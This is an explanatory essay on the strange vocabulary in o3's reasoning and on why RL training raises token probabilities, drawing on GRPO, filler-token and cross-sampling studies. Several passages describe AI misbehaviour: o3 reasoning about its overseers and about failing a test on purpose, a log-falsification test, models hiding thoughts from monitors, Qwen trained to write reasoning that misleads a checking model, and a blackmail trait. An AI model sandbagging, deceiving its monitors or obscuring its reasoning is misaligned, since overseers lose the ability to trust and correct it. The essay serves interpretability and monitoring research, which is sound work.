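The written reasoning of o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025, contains strings such as "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". They can appear in passages that otherwise make sense, such as one where the model considers who might check its work. The words became widely known through a 2025 paper on training that discourages models from secretly pursuing their own goals, by Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception. Nobody has traced "marinade" to a particular reward, as OpenAI did with "goblin", and researchers still disagree about whether such words serve any function for the model.

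### How common the words are

Schoen and colleagues found the words by comparing word frequencies in the model's reasoning with those in general web text and picking out the extreme cases. 1a3orn (2025) reports in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* that "marinade" was 8,344 times as frequent in o3's reasoning on science questions as in normal human text, and 6,943 times as frequent in tests of the model's alignment. If people write "marinade" once in a million words, o3 used it about once in every 120 words of its reasoning on science questions. For "overshadow", the ratio reached about 60,000 on science questions.

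These ratios use human text as the baseline, so they can't show on their own that reinforcement learning made the words common. They also don't show how the words cluster. One reader who searched a set of published transcripts found "marinade" 114 times, 100 of them in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade". If the first three words nearly always lead to the fourth, the token advantage of "marinade" is close to zero even if the phrase is useful. An experimenter would have to remove the whole phrase to test whether it is useful.

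### Growth during training

Better evidence comes from checkpoints, copies of a model that developers save during training. Schoen and colleagues found that the unusual vocabulary became more frequent over o3's capability training, the reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. In March 2026, OpenAI tracked some less conspicuous words over the same stage, including "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". These were rare early on but became more common, and a larger share of their uses referred to graders or overseers outside the scenario the model was in. The researchers had to read extensively by hand to spot them, presumably because a sentence about "watchers" reads almost normally.

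"Redwood" is an odder case. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, but the model used the name loosely for things related to evaluation, deception or alignment. In the five test scenarios that OpenAI examined most closely, the model wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI".

A log-probability shift could show that "watchers" had become more likely after a given prefix, but not that the word's meaning had changed.

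Longer reasoning could explain the growth. OpenAI checked this for reasoning about oversight in general, but not for words like "marinade". In a scenario that tests whether the model will falsify logs, the share of answers with reasoning about oversight rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant, so length can't be the whole explanation there. The growth shows that something in capability training favoured the vocabulary, but not that the words raised the reward.

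### Models released since

METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, published excerpts from the reasoning of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that still contain words such as "marinade" and "illusions". GPT-5 also wrote long rows of dots. According to the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, Apollo found that 0.55% of that model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context, but they were more frequent when the reasoning had degenerated into loops.

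Schoen and colleagues did not find the vocabulary in gpt-oss-120b. This is unfortunate, because OpenAI has released that model's weights and outsiders could have freely run experiments on the vocabulary.

For a newer model, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT 6 Astra* reports no evidence of reasoning concealed inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text. This doesn't show whether the odd words have gone, because a model could write "marinade" constantly without hiding anything in it.

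### Leftovers of training

One explanation is that the words appeared alongside successful reasoning without contributing to it. 1a3orn calls such words spandrels, a term from evolutionary biology for by-products with no function of their own. A loan-application task illustrates a closely related idea, "vestigial reasoning".

Suppose a model must approve or reject loans, and the hidden rule behind the reward is to approve Canadians. Early in training, it happens to approve a Canadian after writing a paragraph about her steady income. The reward reinforces the paragraph along with the decision. Over time, the model learns to react to nationality directly, without writing about it. The paragraph about income is now useless, but it doesn't lower the reward, so training does little to remove it. Researchers trained a model on a task like this, then made it answer without written reasoning. It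 mostly gave the same decisions, with a small loss of accuracy.

Some vestigial text may once have been useful. If the hidden rule favours applicants with high incomes, writing about income probably helps the model reach the right decision early in training, and the model can keep doing it after it stops helping. It is harder to explain the spread of a word that never helped, since training does not, on average, raise the probability of a token that has no effect on reward. Such a word would have to spread through chance in small groups of rollouts, through the way GRPO divides by length, or through weights it shares with useful text.

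Developers at Meta described something similar in CWM, a model for writing code. In a passage quoted in the discussion of 1a3orn's post, they write that gibberish usually lowers the reward and declines at first, but can increase later "when some successful gibberish trajectories get reinforced". This fits the leftover account well but doesn't prove it, because gibberish that helped would also occur in successful rollouts.

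### Words that acquired a use

The words might instead be a kind of shorthand. 1a3orn suggests that a model could start by using a few English words in slightly unusual senses, and that these senses could then drift further from ordinary English because they help it solve problems. "Watchers" is the most convincing example. "Overshadow" and "disclaim" also appear in forms that fit the grammar of the sentence, as in "This overshadows user instruction", which would be strange if they were pure padding. Sceptics reply that "overshadows" has more or less its ordinary meaning there. "Marinade" doesn't seem to fit the grammar of its sentences.

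Meaningless words could also be useful, because a model does another round of computation for every token it writes. Jozdien, a researcher who has studied illegible reasoning, combines this idea with the leftover account and proposes that the words carry none of the reasoning, but that the model has come to do some of its reasoning while writing them. 1a3orn adds that a long run of filler might weaken the influence of an unproductive line of thought by pushing it further back in the text. In one o3 transcript, the model repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, writes "Ok I'm going insane", and then returns to the problem.

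DeepSeek-AI's experience with mixed languages is some indirect evidence that the strange words are useful. Rewarding its model for keeping to one language slightly lowered performance, whereas 1a3orn argues that removing a purely random drift in wording should not. I would not put much weight on this evidence, because any second reward trades off to some extent against the reward for right answers.

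### Repetition from safety fine-tuning

Schoen has since proposed that the most degenerate passages have a separate origin. He examined o3 checkpoints from before safety training and reported that loops such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" were far rarer there than in the released model. During safety training, OpenAI fine-tuned o3 on examples that included written reasoning about its safety rules.

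The strange words appeared before safety training. A sample from that stage, in the discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, contains "bigger vantage" and "overshadow parted illusions". The model was working out whether to fail a test on purpose, and a reader can follow the argument around these phrases. So capability training probably produced the words, and safety training may have turned them into loops. However, only a few transcripts from the earlier checkpoints are public, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the fine-tuning from that of the rest of safety training.

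Another suggestion is that the model writes strangely to hide its thoughts from people. 1a3orn finds this unlikely, because a model with that aim should write strangely most often when someone is probably checking, yet "marinade" was somewhat rarer (by about a sixth) in the alignment tests than on science questions.

### What deleting or replacing the words would show

These accounts predict different results if an experimenter edits the odd words in the reasoning and lets the model finish its answer:

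| If the words are... | Delete them | Replace them with other meaningless words | Replace them with plain English equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftovers | Little or no change | Little or no change | Little or no change |
| Shorthand | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Useful filler | Accuracy falls somewhat | Little change, if any filler will do | Little change |

The safety-training account isn't in the table because it concerns where the loops came from, and they could be useful or useless whatever their origin. OpenAI could test this account by repeating the fine-tuning from the same checkpoint with different examples and counting the loops.

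Deletion alone can mislead. A model that has always written "marinade" at a certain point may do worse without it simply because the text is now unfamiliar. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) trained Qwen3-235B to reason about two questions in turn. The reward depended on the second answer, with a penalty for discussing the second question in the first piece of reasoning. Accuracy on the second question was 96.5%. It fell to 94.4% when they removed the first piece of reasoning, but recovered fully when they put a single random token in its place, so accuracy depended on having some text there, whatever its content.

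No one appears to have published a deletion test for o3's odd words. Outsiders would struggle to run one because OpenAI shows users only summaries of o3's reasoning and does not let them adjust individual token probabilities in its reasoning models.

### Showing o3 its own vocabulary

As a rough substitute, a user asked o3 to invent a sudoku and scattered "disclaim", "marinade", "illusions" and similar words through the request. The model started on the puzzle without commenting on them. When he used "glitch", "quantum", "buffer" and other random words instead, o3 commented on them and treated them as a stylistic choice. He tentatively concluded that the odd words work like padding, slightly changing the model's internal state without having a meaning.

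Another user repeated the experiment and was not convinced. With the same random words, o3's only relevant comment was about a "more glitchy feel", and "glitch" is a more natural theme for a sudoku than "disclaim". With near-synonyms of the odd words, such as "renounce" and "sauce", it made one brief and inaccurate remark. Training also exposes models to a lot of stray text, and ignoring it usually works best. Both users read summaries of o3's reasoning, so the full reasoning may have included comments on the odd words that they never saw.

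A few single runs establish very little. Even a reliable difference would only show how o3 responds to these words in a request, which may not be how it uses them in its own reasoning. In another informal test, o3 had to work out what a string of its odd words meant. It tried ciphers and anagrams, then wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times, apparently without connecting its own output with the puzzle. The loop looks useless, which slightly favours the leftover account for repetition of this kind.

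### Illegible reasoning in R1 and QwQ

If reinforcement learning tends to produce strange text, other developers' models should write it too. In a 2025 paper, Jozdien reported illegible reasoning in several models, including DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. For R1, he collected three answers to each of 100 difficult science questions and had GPT-4o score the reasoning, with higher scores for text that was harder to read. The average score was 4.3, and some of the reasoning was complete gibberish.

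nostalgebraist (2026), in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, suspected the company that had run the model. Anyone can host R1, and a faulty set-up can make it produce nonsense. He ran Jozdien's code again with a different host, Novita, in place of the original one, Targon. The average fell to 2.3. The share of answers with a score of 5 or more fell from 34.9% to 0.5%, and R1 got 40.5% of the questions right instead of 36.6%.

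Of the 60 least legible answers in the original run, 42 were wrong. nostalgebraist takes this, together with Novita's better results on the same questions, as evidence that the gibberish was not helping. But a faulty set-up can cause both gibberish and wrong answers, and the model might have done even worse with the gibberish removed and the fault still in place. Jozdien makes the related point that illegible reasoning could help a model, but less than the legible reasoning it might have written instead.

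Jozdien accepts that the hosting problem undermines some of his paper's claims. He still thinks that other results suggest the models get some use out of illegible text, and that the QwQ results depend less on the host, though he isn't confident of this. In one of his tests, with 100 answers to each of 100 questions, legibility barely correlated with correctness overall. This could be because the gibberish is useless, or because it helps on some questions and hurts on others.

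The R1 result is therefore poor evidence for any account of the odd words. The hosting problem does not explain o3's vocabulary, which OpenAI's researchers observed in their own model and saw grow from one checkpoint to the next.

### Can meaningless tokens help?

Baherwani and colleagues tested directly whether models can benefit from tokens that carry no information about the problem. They had 13 models answer questions without written reasoning, either immediately or after a filler sequence that was the same for every question, such as the numbers from 1 to 100. Each prompt included ten solved examples in the same format. The table shows accuracy without and with the counting sequence for five of the models.

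| Model | Multi-step arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% → 26.2% | 33.2% → 30.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

Filler can help some models on some tasks, and its effect depends on the kind of filler. For Qwen3-235B on multiplication, the kinds that lowered accuracy most without solved examples raised it most with five or ten. This complicates the predictions in the table above, because replacing "marinade" with another filler word could change the accuracy even if neither word means anything.

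The benefit need not come from extra work on the problem, either. In one setting, Baherwani and colleagues prevented the model from using the question while it processed the filler, and the gain remained. They suggest that the filler may help by changing how the model distributes its attention or by moving the answer to a later position.

These results make it possible, but not likely, that filler words help o3. The models in the experiment had only the filler in which to do extra computation, while o3 writes long stretches of ordinary reasoning, so a few empty words add little. The gains from filler were also small compared with those from normal written reasoning.

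The training experiments are more favourable to the leftover account, because reinforcement learning gave a model strong preferences among words that barely helped it. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B by reinforcement learning and let it write its own filler, after examples that used many kinds. On multiplication, the model settled within about 30 steps on the NATO alphabet, colours and fruits. Its chance of getting at least one of eight attempts right was only about 1 percentage point higher than without filler, and no advantage from filler persisted when they tested the trained model.

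This is the clearest demonstration that such a thing can happen, but it happened in an unusual way. The trainers calculated advantages only for the answer tokens, so the filler's probabilities changed indirectly, through the weights that produce both. If o3's training reinforced its reasoning tokens directly, as GRPO does, it would have been more likely to distinguish useful words from useless ones.

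Models can also learn to use a word in a particular way because doing so earns reward. In another run, Baherwani and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-235B for answering correctly while writing reasoning that would mislead a base model. Qwen3-235B learned to state the right answer early, write a word such as "wait" or "however", and then argue for a wrong answer. The trained model treated the word as a cue to return to its first answer, while the base model followed the argument to the wrong conclusion. Someone reading only the transcripts would probably have taken "wait" for an ordinary sign of second thoughts.

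## Training experiments: why a token's probability rises

Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the training that made "goblin" and "marinade" common, but researchers can train smaller models and measure how each update changes token probabilities. In GRPO, each token carries its rollout's advantage, which is positive for successful rollouts and negative for failed ones. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, May 2026) found that nearly half of all tokens do not move in the direction of their advantage, where a positive advantage should make a token more likely and a negative one less likely.

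### Token flipping

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen models on mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per prompt, and recorded each token's log-probability just before and just after single GRPO updates. They classified the tokens as boosted, suppressed or stable. The proportions of each class and the sizes of the changes were very similar in successful and failed rollouts. The log-probabilities of nearly half of the tokens moved in the opposite direction to the sign of their rollout's advantage, which the researchers call token flipping.

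If the sign of the advantage made no difference, half of the tokens would change probability in the direction opposite to it. Knowing whether a rollout succeeded is therefore almost no help in predicting whether one of its tokens will become more or less likely. A good update would make a wrong digit less likely even in a successful rollout, so this doesn't mean that training is failing.

The earlier "wait" example included a flip: the expected push on the word was upward even though rollouts containing it had a negative average advantage. But that calculation gave each prefix its own scores and compared many rollouts that shared one prefix. In a real batch, hardly any two rollouts share a long prefix, so most flips must come from the weights that all prefixes share.

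### How one token's update moves another

The effect of shared weights follows from a short derivation. Let g_k be the gradient of token k's log-probability, a list with one number for each weight in the model. Each number gives the rate at which the log-probability rises as that weight increases. GRPO multiplies each token's gradient by its advantage A_k and adds up the results. With N tokens in the batch and a step size of η,

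change in weights = (η/N) Σ A_k g_k.

For a small step, the change in token j's log-probability is the inner product of g_j with the change in weights, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding the products. Therefore

Δ ln p_j ≈ (η/N) Σ A_k (g_j · g_k) = (η/N) [A_j |g_j|² + Σ_{k≠j} A_k (g_j · g_k)].

The first part in the square brackets is the self-term. Since |g_j|² cannot be negative, the self-term always moves a token's probability in the direction of its own advantage. The second part, the coupling term, adds up the influence of every other token in the batch. If g_j · g_k is positive, the same weight changes raise both tokens' probabilities, so reinforcing k also raises the probability of j, and penalising k lowers it.

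Suppose a word occurs once in a successful rollout, with an advantage of +1 and |g_j|² = 0.9. It also occurs once in each of three failed rollouts with advantages of −1, and the inner product of g_j with the gradient at each of those occurrences is 0.4. The advantage-weighted sum is 0.9 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.3, so the word becomes less likely after the prefix from the first rollout, even though that rollout succeeded.

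Computing these inner products for all the weights is expensive. Cheng and colleagues therefore approximate them with the model's last layer, which turns an internal summary of the prefix, a list of numbers h, into a score for every token. For this layer the inner product splits into two factors:

g_j · g_k ≈ (h_j · h_k) × (r_j · r_k).

The first factor measures how similarly the model represents the two prefixes. In the second, r_j is the list of pushes on the tokens' scores, which is 1 minus the probability for the token that the model drew and minus the probability for every other token. If both draws produced the same word, with probabilities p_j and p_k, the second factor is

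(1 − p_j)(1 − p_k) + overlap,

where the overlap multiplies each other token's probabilities at the two prefixes and adds up the products. The researchers leave the overlap out of their simplified formula. It is never negative and never larger than the rest, so the simplification can understate the factor by up to half, but the pattern remains:

| Word's probability at the first prefix | At the second prefix | (1 − p_j)(1 − p_k) |
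|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.90 |
| 5% | 95% | 0.05 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.0025 |

Coupling between two occurrences of a word is strongest when the model gave the word a low probability both times. When the model is almost certain of a token, sampling it leads to hardly any change in the weights, so it has little effect on the token's probability at the other occurrence.

For two different tokens, the second factor is usually close to zero, but it can be far from zero when the prefixes are alike and the tokens are the main alternatives there. If "wait" and "so" each have a probability of 50% at both prefixes, the factor between a draw of "wait" and a draw of "so" is −0.5, so penalising "so" raises the probability of "wait". This caused the flip in the earlier example.

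The measurements fit the derivation. The similarity between prefixes was generally positive, and higher when the same token followed both. The second factor was mostly zero. When it was nonzero, the two tokens were usually identical. The full contribution was largest where both positions had high entropy.

### Removing coupled tokens from an update

The formula is approximate and assumes a small step, so Cheng and colleagues also tested it by intervening on real updates. They picked a candidate token, then made one update with the whole batch and another with a chosen set of tokens removed from the training objective. If the candidate's log-probability was higher after the full update than after the reduced one, the removed tokens had boosted it.

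Removing random tokens showed a boost for about 50% of candidates, as expected by chance, while removing low-confidence occurrences of the same token showed a boost for about 75%. The share was almost the same whether the researchers updated only the last layer or all the weights, which supports the approximation. Removing more coupled tokens made the effect larger.

This is direct evidence about why training raises a token's probability, because everything except the removed tokens stayed the same. A word's probability after one prefix rises partly because of training on other places where the model wrote the same word. But the experiment covers only one update, and a finished model results from hundreds or thousands, whose effects may accumulate or cancel.

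*Token Hidden Reward* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses a closely related formula to score each token by how much its update raises the probability of the correct answers in its group. Most scores were close to zero, and a small set of tokens dominated. Correct and incorrect answers both contained some tokens whose updates raised that probability and some whose updates lowered it. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on the dominant tokens alone gave an average accuracy of 43.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 42.7% for ordinary GRPO. With a smaller model, both methods averaged 34.8%.

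The sign of the score is less informative than its size. Deng and colleagues expected that giving more weight to tokens with positive scores would improve the model's single best answer, while favouring tokens with negative scores would instead keep alternative answers available. Both changes improved the single best answer in all three models they trained, and favouring negative tokens did slightly better in two of them. A high score describes a token's influence on the update, but it does not show that the token helped to produce the answer in which it occurred.

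### The cancellation hypothesis

When Cheng and colleagues trained only on successful rollouts, flipping became much rarer. The formula predicts this because, without negative advantages, nearly all the tokens coupled to a word raise its probability.

The kinds of words that training made more likely also changed. The researchers grouped tokens by part of speech and calculated each group's share of the total increase in log-probability. When they trained only on successful rollouts, the increase was concentrated in what they call template tokens, such as symbols and determiners. With ordinary GRPO, it shifted towards nouns, verbs and conjunctions. They describe this as a shift from formatting to reasoning. That may be right, but a part-of-speech label cannot show whether a particular "because" contributed to the reasoning.

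Their explanation is the cancellation hypothesis. A formatting token that occurs in every rollout receives pushes up from the successes and pushes down from the failures, and these cancel through the shared weights. A token that is more typical of successes keeps a net push upward. For any feature, let m_i measure how strongly the gradient of rollout i points towards it, and let m̄ be the group's average. The signal that survives is

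S = Σ A_i m_i = Σ A_i (m_i − m̄).

The two sums are equal because the advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero. Dividing S by the number of rollouts gives the covariance between the advantage and the feature. For four rollouts with advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, and with m_i simplified to 1 or 0:

| Feature | m in the four rollouts | S |
|---|---|---|
| A heading that every answer has | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
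| "ratio" | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +2 |
| "maybe" | 0, 1, 1, 1 | −1 |

This resembles the association with success that KTAE calculates explicitly, except that a gradient also depends on places where the word was likely and the model wrote something else. If m_i recorded only whether a word occurs, the confounders would be the same. In the example of the 100 rollouts, m_i for the score of "wait" at the error prefix is +0.25 in the 30 rollouts with the word, −0.75 in the 10 that continued from the error without it, and 0 in the other 60. Its covariance with the advantage is +0.015, whereas the covariance between the advantage and the mere occurrence of "wait" is −0.084, which has the wrong sign.

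Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the surviving signal favours useful tokens. They sampled several continuations from a prefix and several more from the same prefix plus the token, then compared the success rates to estimate the token's advantage. Boosted tokens had higher estimated advantages than suppressed ones in both successful and failed rollouts, but the gap was only on the order of thousandths in success probability. It was largest among roughly the 40% of tokens with the highest entropy, and it shrank or even reversed when nearly all the rollouts in a group had the same outcome.

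This result shows that GRPO's updates differ between better and worse tokens, but not that coupling is the reason. Even with separate scores for each prefix, the expected push is proportional to the token advantage, so some gap would appear anyway. The batching experiments are more informative. Training software usually divides a large batch into mini-batches and updates the model after each one. These experiments divided 1,024 rollouts into four mini-batches. With random assignment, all eight rollouts for a prompt would land in the same mini-batch only about once in 18,000 times. Performance dropped substantially when the researchers deliberately put successes and failures into separate mini-batches.

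They also tried two remedies, keeping each prompt's rollouts together and balancing successes against failures within each update:

| Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks | Standard | Prompts kept together | Outcomes balanced | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8% | 42.3% | 42.4% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9% | 33.7% | 35.5% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1% | 50.2% | 50.1% | 50.8% |

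The gain for the 7-billion-parameter model is partly due to its standard run collapsing during training. Balancing also discards some rollouts, so the runs used different amounts of sampling. Still, all three models improved under both remedies, as the hypothesis predicts. More stable updates could also help for other reasons, and accuracy alone cannot show which tokens benefited.

### From tokens to traits

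Many habits are broader than a single token. A model may talk about goblins in many different phrases, or reason about its graders without using any fixed word. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD) for such cases, a formal framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more common. The researchers verified it across several training pipelines and models. They hope measurements will give people a common basis for testing arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative, and that developers will be able to remove the pressures behind misaligned traits instead of treating the symptoms.

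The behavioural selection model is the simplest of the qualitative arguments. *Physics of RL* summarises it as the claim that a pattern of thought correlated with high reward will become more common. In the paper's toy model, even a pattern that is very rare at first can come to dominate if the training tasks are diverse enough.

The example of the 100 rollouts shows why it helps to separate pressures, although the arithmetic here is not TSD's own formalism. Take an idealised update that multiplies each rollout's probability by the exponential of its reward times a small step size η, then rescales. If a share q of rollouts has some trait, then

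change in q ≈ η × q(1 − q) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it).

Let the trait be that the answer contains "wait". Its share is 30%, and the average rewards are 0.4 with it and 0.8 without it, so the change is −0.084η and the word becomes rarer. This number combines two opposite changes:

| Change | Effect on the share of answers with "wait" |
|---|---|
| The model makes the error less often | −0.099η |
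| The model writes "wait" more often after the error | +0.015η |
| Total | −0.084η |

"Wait" appears less often as training proceeds, but its log-probability after an error rises. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the falling count that training discourages the word.

A reward for playfulness can select for "goblin" without scoring the word itself, so even a perfect account of such selection pressures may not show whether the reward scores the word. The result also depends on how the researcher defines the trait, since "mentions a goblin", "uses a creature metaphor" and "is playful" can each have a different covariance with the same reward.

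### Rare tokens and noisy updates

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, found that low-probability tokens influence updates disproportionately because their gradients are large. This hinders learning about high-probability tokens, whose gradients are small but important for performance. The paper's two methods for weakening the gradients from low-probability tokens improved results by up to 46.2% on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver must work out who is lying.

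The large gradients follow from the formula for r. Suppose "wait" has a probability of 2% after some prefix, and "so" has the other 98%. The pushes on the two scores are ±0.98 if the model draws "wait" and ±0.02 if it draws "so". The gradient in the last layer is therefore 49 times as large for "wait".

This is consistent with the earlier result that a rare token's probability rises slowly even when the token helps a lot, which was about averages. Because the model draws "so" 49 times as often as "wait", the two kinds of draw contribute equally to the total size of the pushes over many rollouts, as long as their advantages are similar in size. But the noise depends on the squares of the pushes, and draws of "wait" account for 98% of their sum. A rare token's probability therefore tends to stay about the same for long periods and then jump when the model happens to draw the token, up or down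 depending on how that one rollout scored.

Ignoring rare tokens altogether would probably be a mistake. They mostly occur at uncertain positions, and Cheng and colleagues found the clearest difference between boosted and suppressed tokens when they included many such positions. But a sudden rise in a rare token's probability early in training is weak evidence that the token contributed to reward.

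### How a token with no effect on reward can spread

Sampling noise is the simplest reason a token's probability rises. Suppose that 8 of 16 rollouts are correct and that a word with no influence on the outcome occurs in 4 of the 16. In 57% of such groups, the word will be split unevenly between correct and incorrect rollouts, which pushes its probability up or down. These pushes average zero, but their sum tends to drift away from zero as groups accumulate. After 10,000 independent groups, the sum is typically about 100 times as large as a single push, in either direction.

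*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) loosely illustrates how chance can affect what a model learns to say. Zhong trained a small model 60 times with GRPO, from the same starting point and on the same prompts in the same order. One run produced a model that praised the Party, another a model that professed love for the universe, and a third a model that wrote hyphenated word salad. The model chose its own rewards, under one of two instructions, so an early accident could change later rewards and reinforce itself. A fixed reward would probably produce less variety, but repeating a run with different random draws is still a good way to test whether any word spread by chance, because such a word should rise in some runs and fall in others.

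Shared parameters can consistently raise a word's probability even where the word is useless. If "wait" helps after errors, training raises its probability there, and the shared parameters also raise it at similar prefixes where no error has occurred. An experimenter could check whether the useful occurrences cause this second increase by removing only them from the training objective, as in the masked updates.

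A word can also become more common because it appears in solutions that use a method training favours. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, applied the inner-product formula to complete answers instead of tokens. Correct answers to the same problem were much more strongly coupled when they used the same method than when they used different ones, so rewarding one answer also makes others that use its method more likely. Huang and colleagues argue that training therefore tends to concentrate on a single strategy. Their proof depends on idealised conditions, but the measured coupling alone is enough to make a word more common. If the model begins its coordinate-geometry solutions with "let us set the stage", and training comes to favour coordinate geometry, the phrase will become more common too. Averaging over more rollouts would not remove this effect,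 because the phrase really is associated with reward.

Estimator bias is a third reason a token's probability can rise. The average update differs from the one that would raise expected reward, so a neutral token can be pushed steadily in one direction. GRPO's division by length and its clipping can both have this effect, as the theory section described. Splitting a prompt's rollouts across mini-batches may add to it. Suppose a group has two successes and two failures, and the successes are used in an earlier update than the failures. The first update raises the probability of everything the answers have in common, including headings and stock phrases. The later update lowers it again, but may not exactly undo the first because the model has changed and clipping may limit the update. With random splitting, successes come first about as often as failures, so much of this is extra noise and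 not bias. To test whether such details caused a word's rise, a developer could retrain with the same reward and change only the estimator.

When a model's outputs are reused as training data, as OpenAI suspects happened with "goblin", a word can spread without being rewarded at that stage. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found that filtering the fine-tuning examples is often a surprisingly poor remedy for unwanted traits. They studied three traits in a version of Gemini that had received only supervised fine-tuning, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a highly contrived scenario. Those two traits came largely from the teacher, the model that wrote the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed both traits, but dropping the prompts from the data did not.

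Something in the teacher's remaining answers must have carried the traits, although Engels and Nanda could not identify the examples or features responsible. The traits were behaviours rather than words, and the third, negative emotion, depended less on the teacher. But if verbal habits pass between models in the same way, deleting every example that contains "goblin" may not be enough to stop the next model from using the word.

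## Generation experiments: swapping tokens between two models

Having two models write an answer together is one way to test whether the tokens that training promotes help the model answer correctly. If the base model writes nearly all of the answer and the trained model supplies a few tokens, any gain in accuracy must come from those tokens and from what the base model writes after them. The Qwen Pilot Team calls this method cross-sampling in *Sparse but Critical*.

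### How cross-sampling works

One model is the writer and the other is the helper. The software repeats four steps for every token:

1. It computes both models' next-token probabilities from the same prefix.
2. It calculates the divergence between them.
3. If the divergence exceeds a threshold and the number of swaps is still below a limit, it draws the next token from the helper. Otherwise, it draws from the writer.
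4. It adds the token to the prefix that both models share.

Once the helper has used up its swaps, the writer finishes the answer alone. In a forward swap, the base model is the writer and the trained model is the helper. This tests whether a few of the trained model's choices are enough to produce its gains. A reverse swap exchanges the roles to test whether those choices are necessary for the gains.

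The Qwen team used Qwen2.5-32B and SimpleRL and DAPO, its two trained versions from the earlier measurements. Each combination answered each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME 32 times.

| Trained model | Direction | Tokens changed per answer | Share of tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Forward | 38 | 3.86% | 8.23% → over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Reverse | 29 | 5% | 25.52% → under 8.3% |
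| DAPO | Forward | 280 | 7.8% | 8.23% → over 44% |
| DAPO | Reverse | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% → under 8.5% |

These counts leave out swaps that did not change the token. With those included, the forward test took 75 swaps with SimpleRL and 410 with DAPO.

Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, so no single swap accounted for the whole change. In the reverse test, most of the base model's tokens were plausible, and many would have seemed interchangeable with the originals to a human reader. On the 2025 AIME, changing 13 tokens per answer raised the base model's accuracy from 5.3% to over 14%, slightly above SimpleRL's 12.71%.

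### How much the design guarantees

Akgül and colleagues ran a similar test in which the models always took their most probable token. Whenever the trained model's top token differed from the base model's, they inserted the trained model's. The accuracy matched the trained model's exactly in all four pairs, but the procedure guaranteed this. Every token is either the top choice of both models or the trained model's replacement, so the finished text is the same as the trained model's own answer.

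Random sampling weakens this guarantee. For a rule that uses KL divergence, the Qwen team prove that

KL(mixed answers ‖ helper's answers) = N₀ × κ ≤ N₀ × ε,

where N₀ is the average number of positions without a swap, κ is the average divergence at those positions and ε is the threshold. In an answer of 1,000 tokens with 75 swaps and a threshold of 0.03, the upper limit is 925 × 0.03, or about 28. That is high enough to allow completely different answers. Hundreds of differences just below the threshold could have added up to a large loss of accuracy, and the experiment shows that they did not. This is the most informative part of the forward result.

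The reverse result is less surprising, because a trained model that takes the base model's token wherever the two differ noticeably behaves almost like the base model. Its accuracy should therefore fall to about the base model's level.

The helper can also pass on parts of the solution. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which is about 10 bits of information. A choice between two equally likely tokens carries one bit, so 38 swaps could in principle transmit the answer several times over. The Qwen team describe the swaps as steering the base model towards reasoning it was already capable of. That may be largely right, but accuracy would also rise if the trained model supplied a correct digit near the end.

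Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, used a base model with 0.6 billion parameters as the writer and a reasoning model with 8 billion as the helper. The helper was not a trained version of the writer. With about 8% of its tokens from the helper, the writer recovered most of the helper's performance and beat its own post-trained version. Successful swaps therefore do not show that the writer already had the ability, or that training produced the helper's better choices.

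### Choosing tokens by the signed shift

In *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, the Qwen team chose which tokens to replace by log-probability shift instead of divergence. The base model draws each token, and if the token's shift is below a negative threshold, a token drawn from the trained model replaces it. With a threshold of −0.5, this happens when the trained model gives the original token less than about 61% of its probability under the base model.

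| Trained model | Tokens replaced | Accuracy with replacements | Accuracy of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, 32B | 8.8% | 51.98% | 52.60% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 32B | 10.8% | 46.15% | 46.15% |
| UniReason, 14B | 5.4% | 53.65% | 54.58% |

These results are again for the 2024 AIME, with a higher length limit than in the first experiment. In all three pairs, choosing positions by divergence took more replacements to reach the trained model's accuracy, and choosing them by the base model's entropy took even more.

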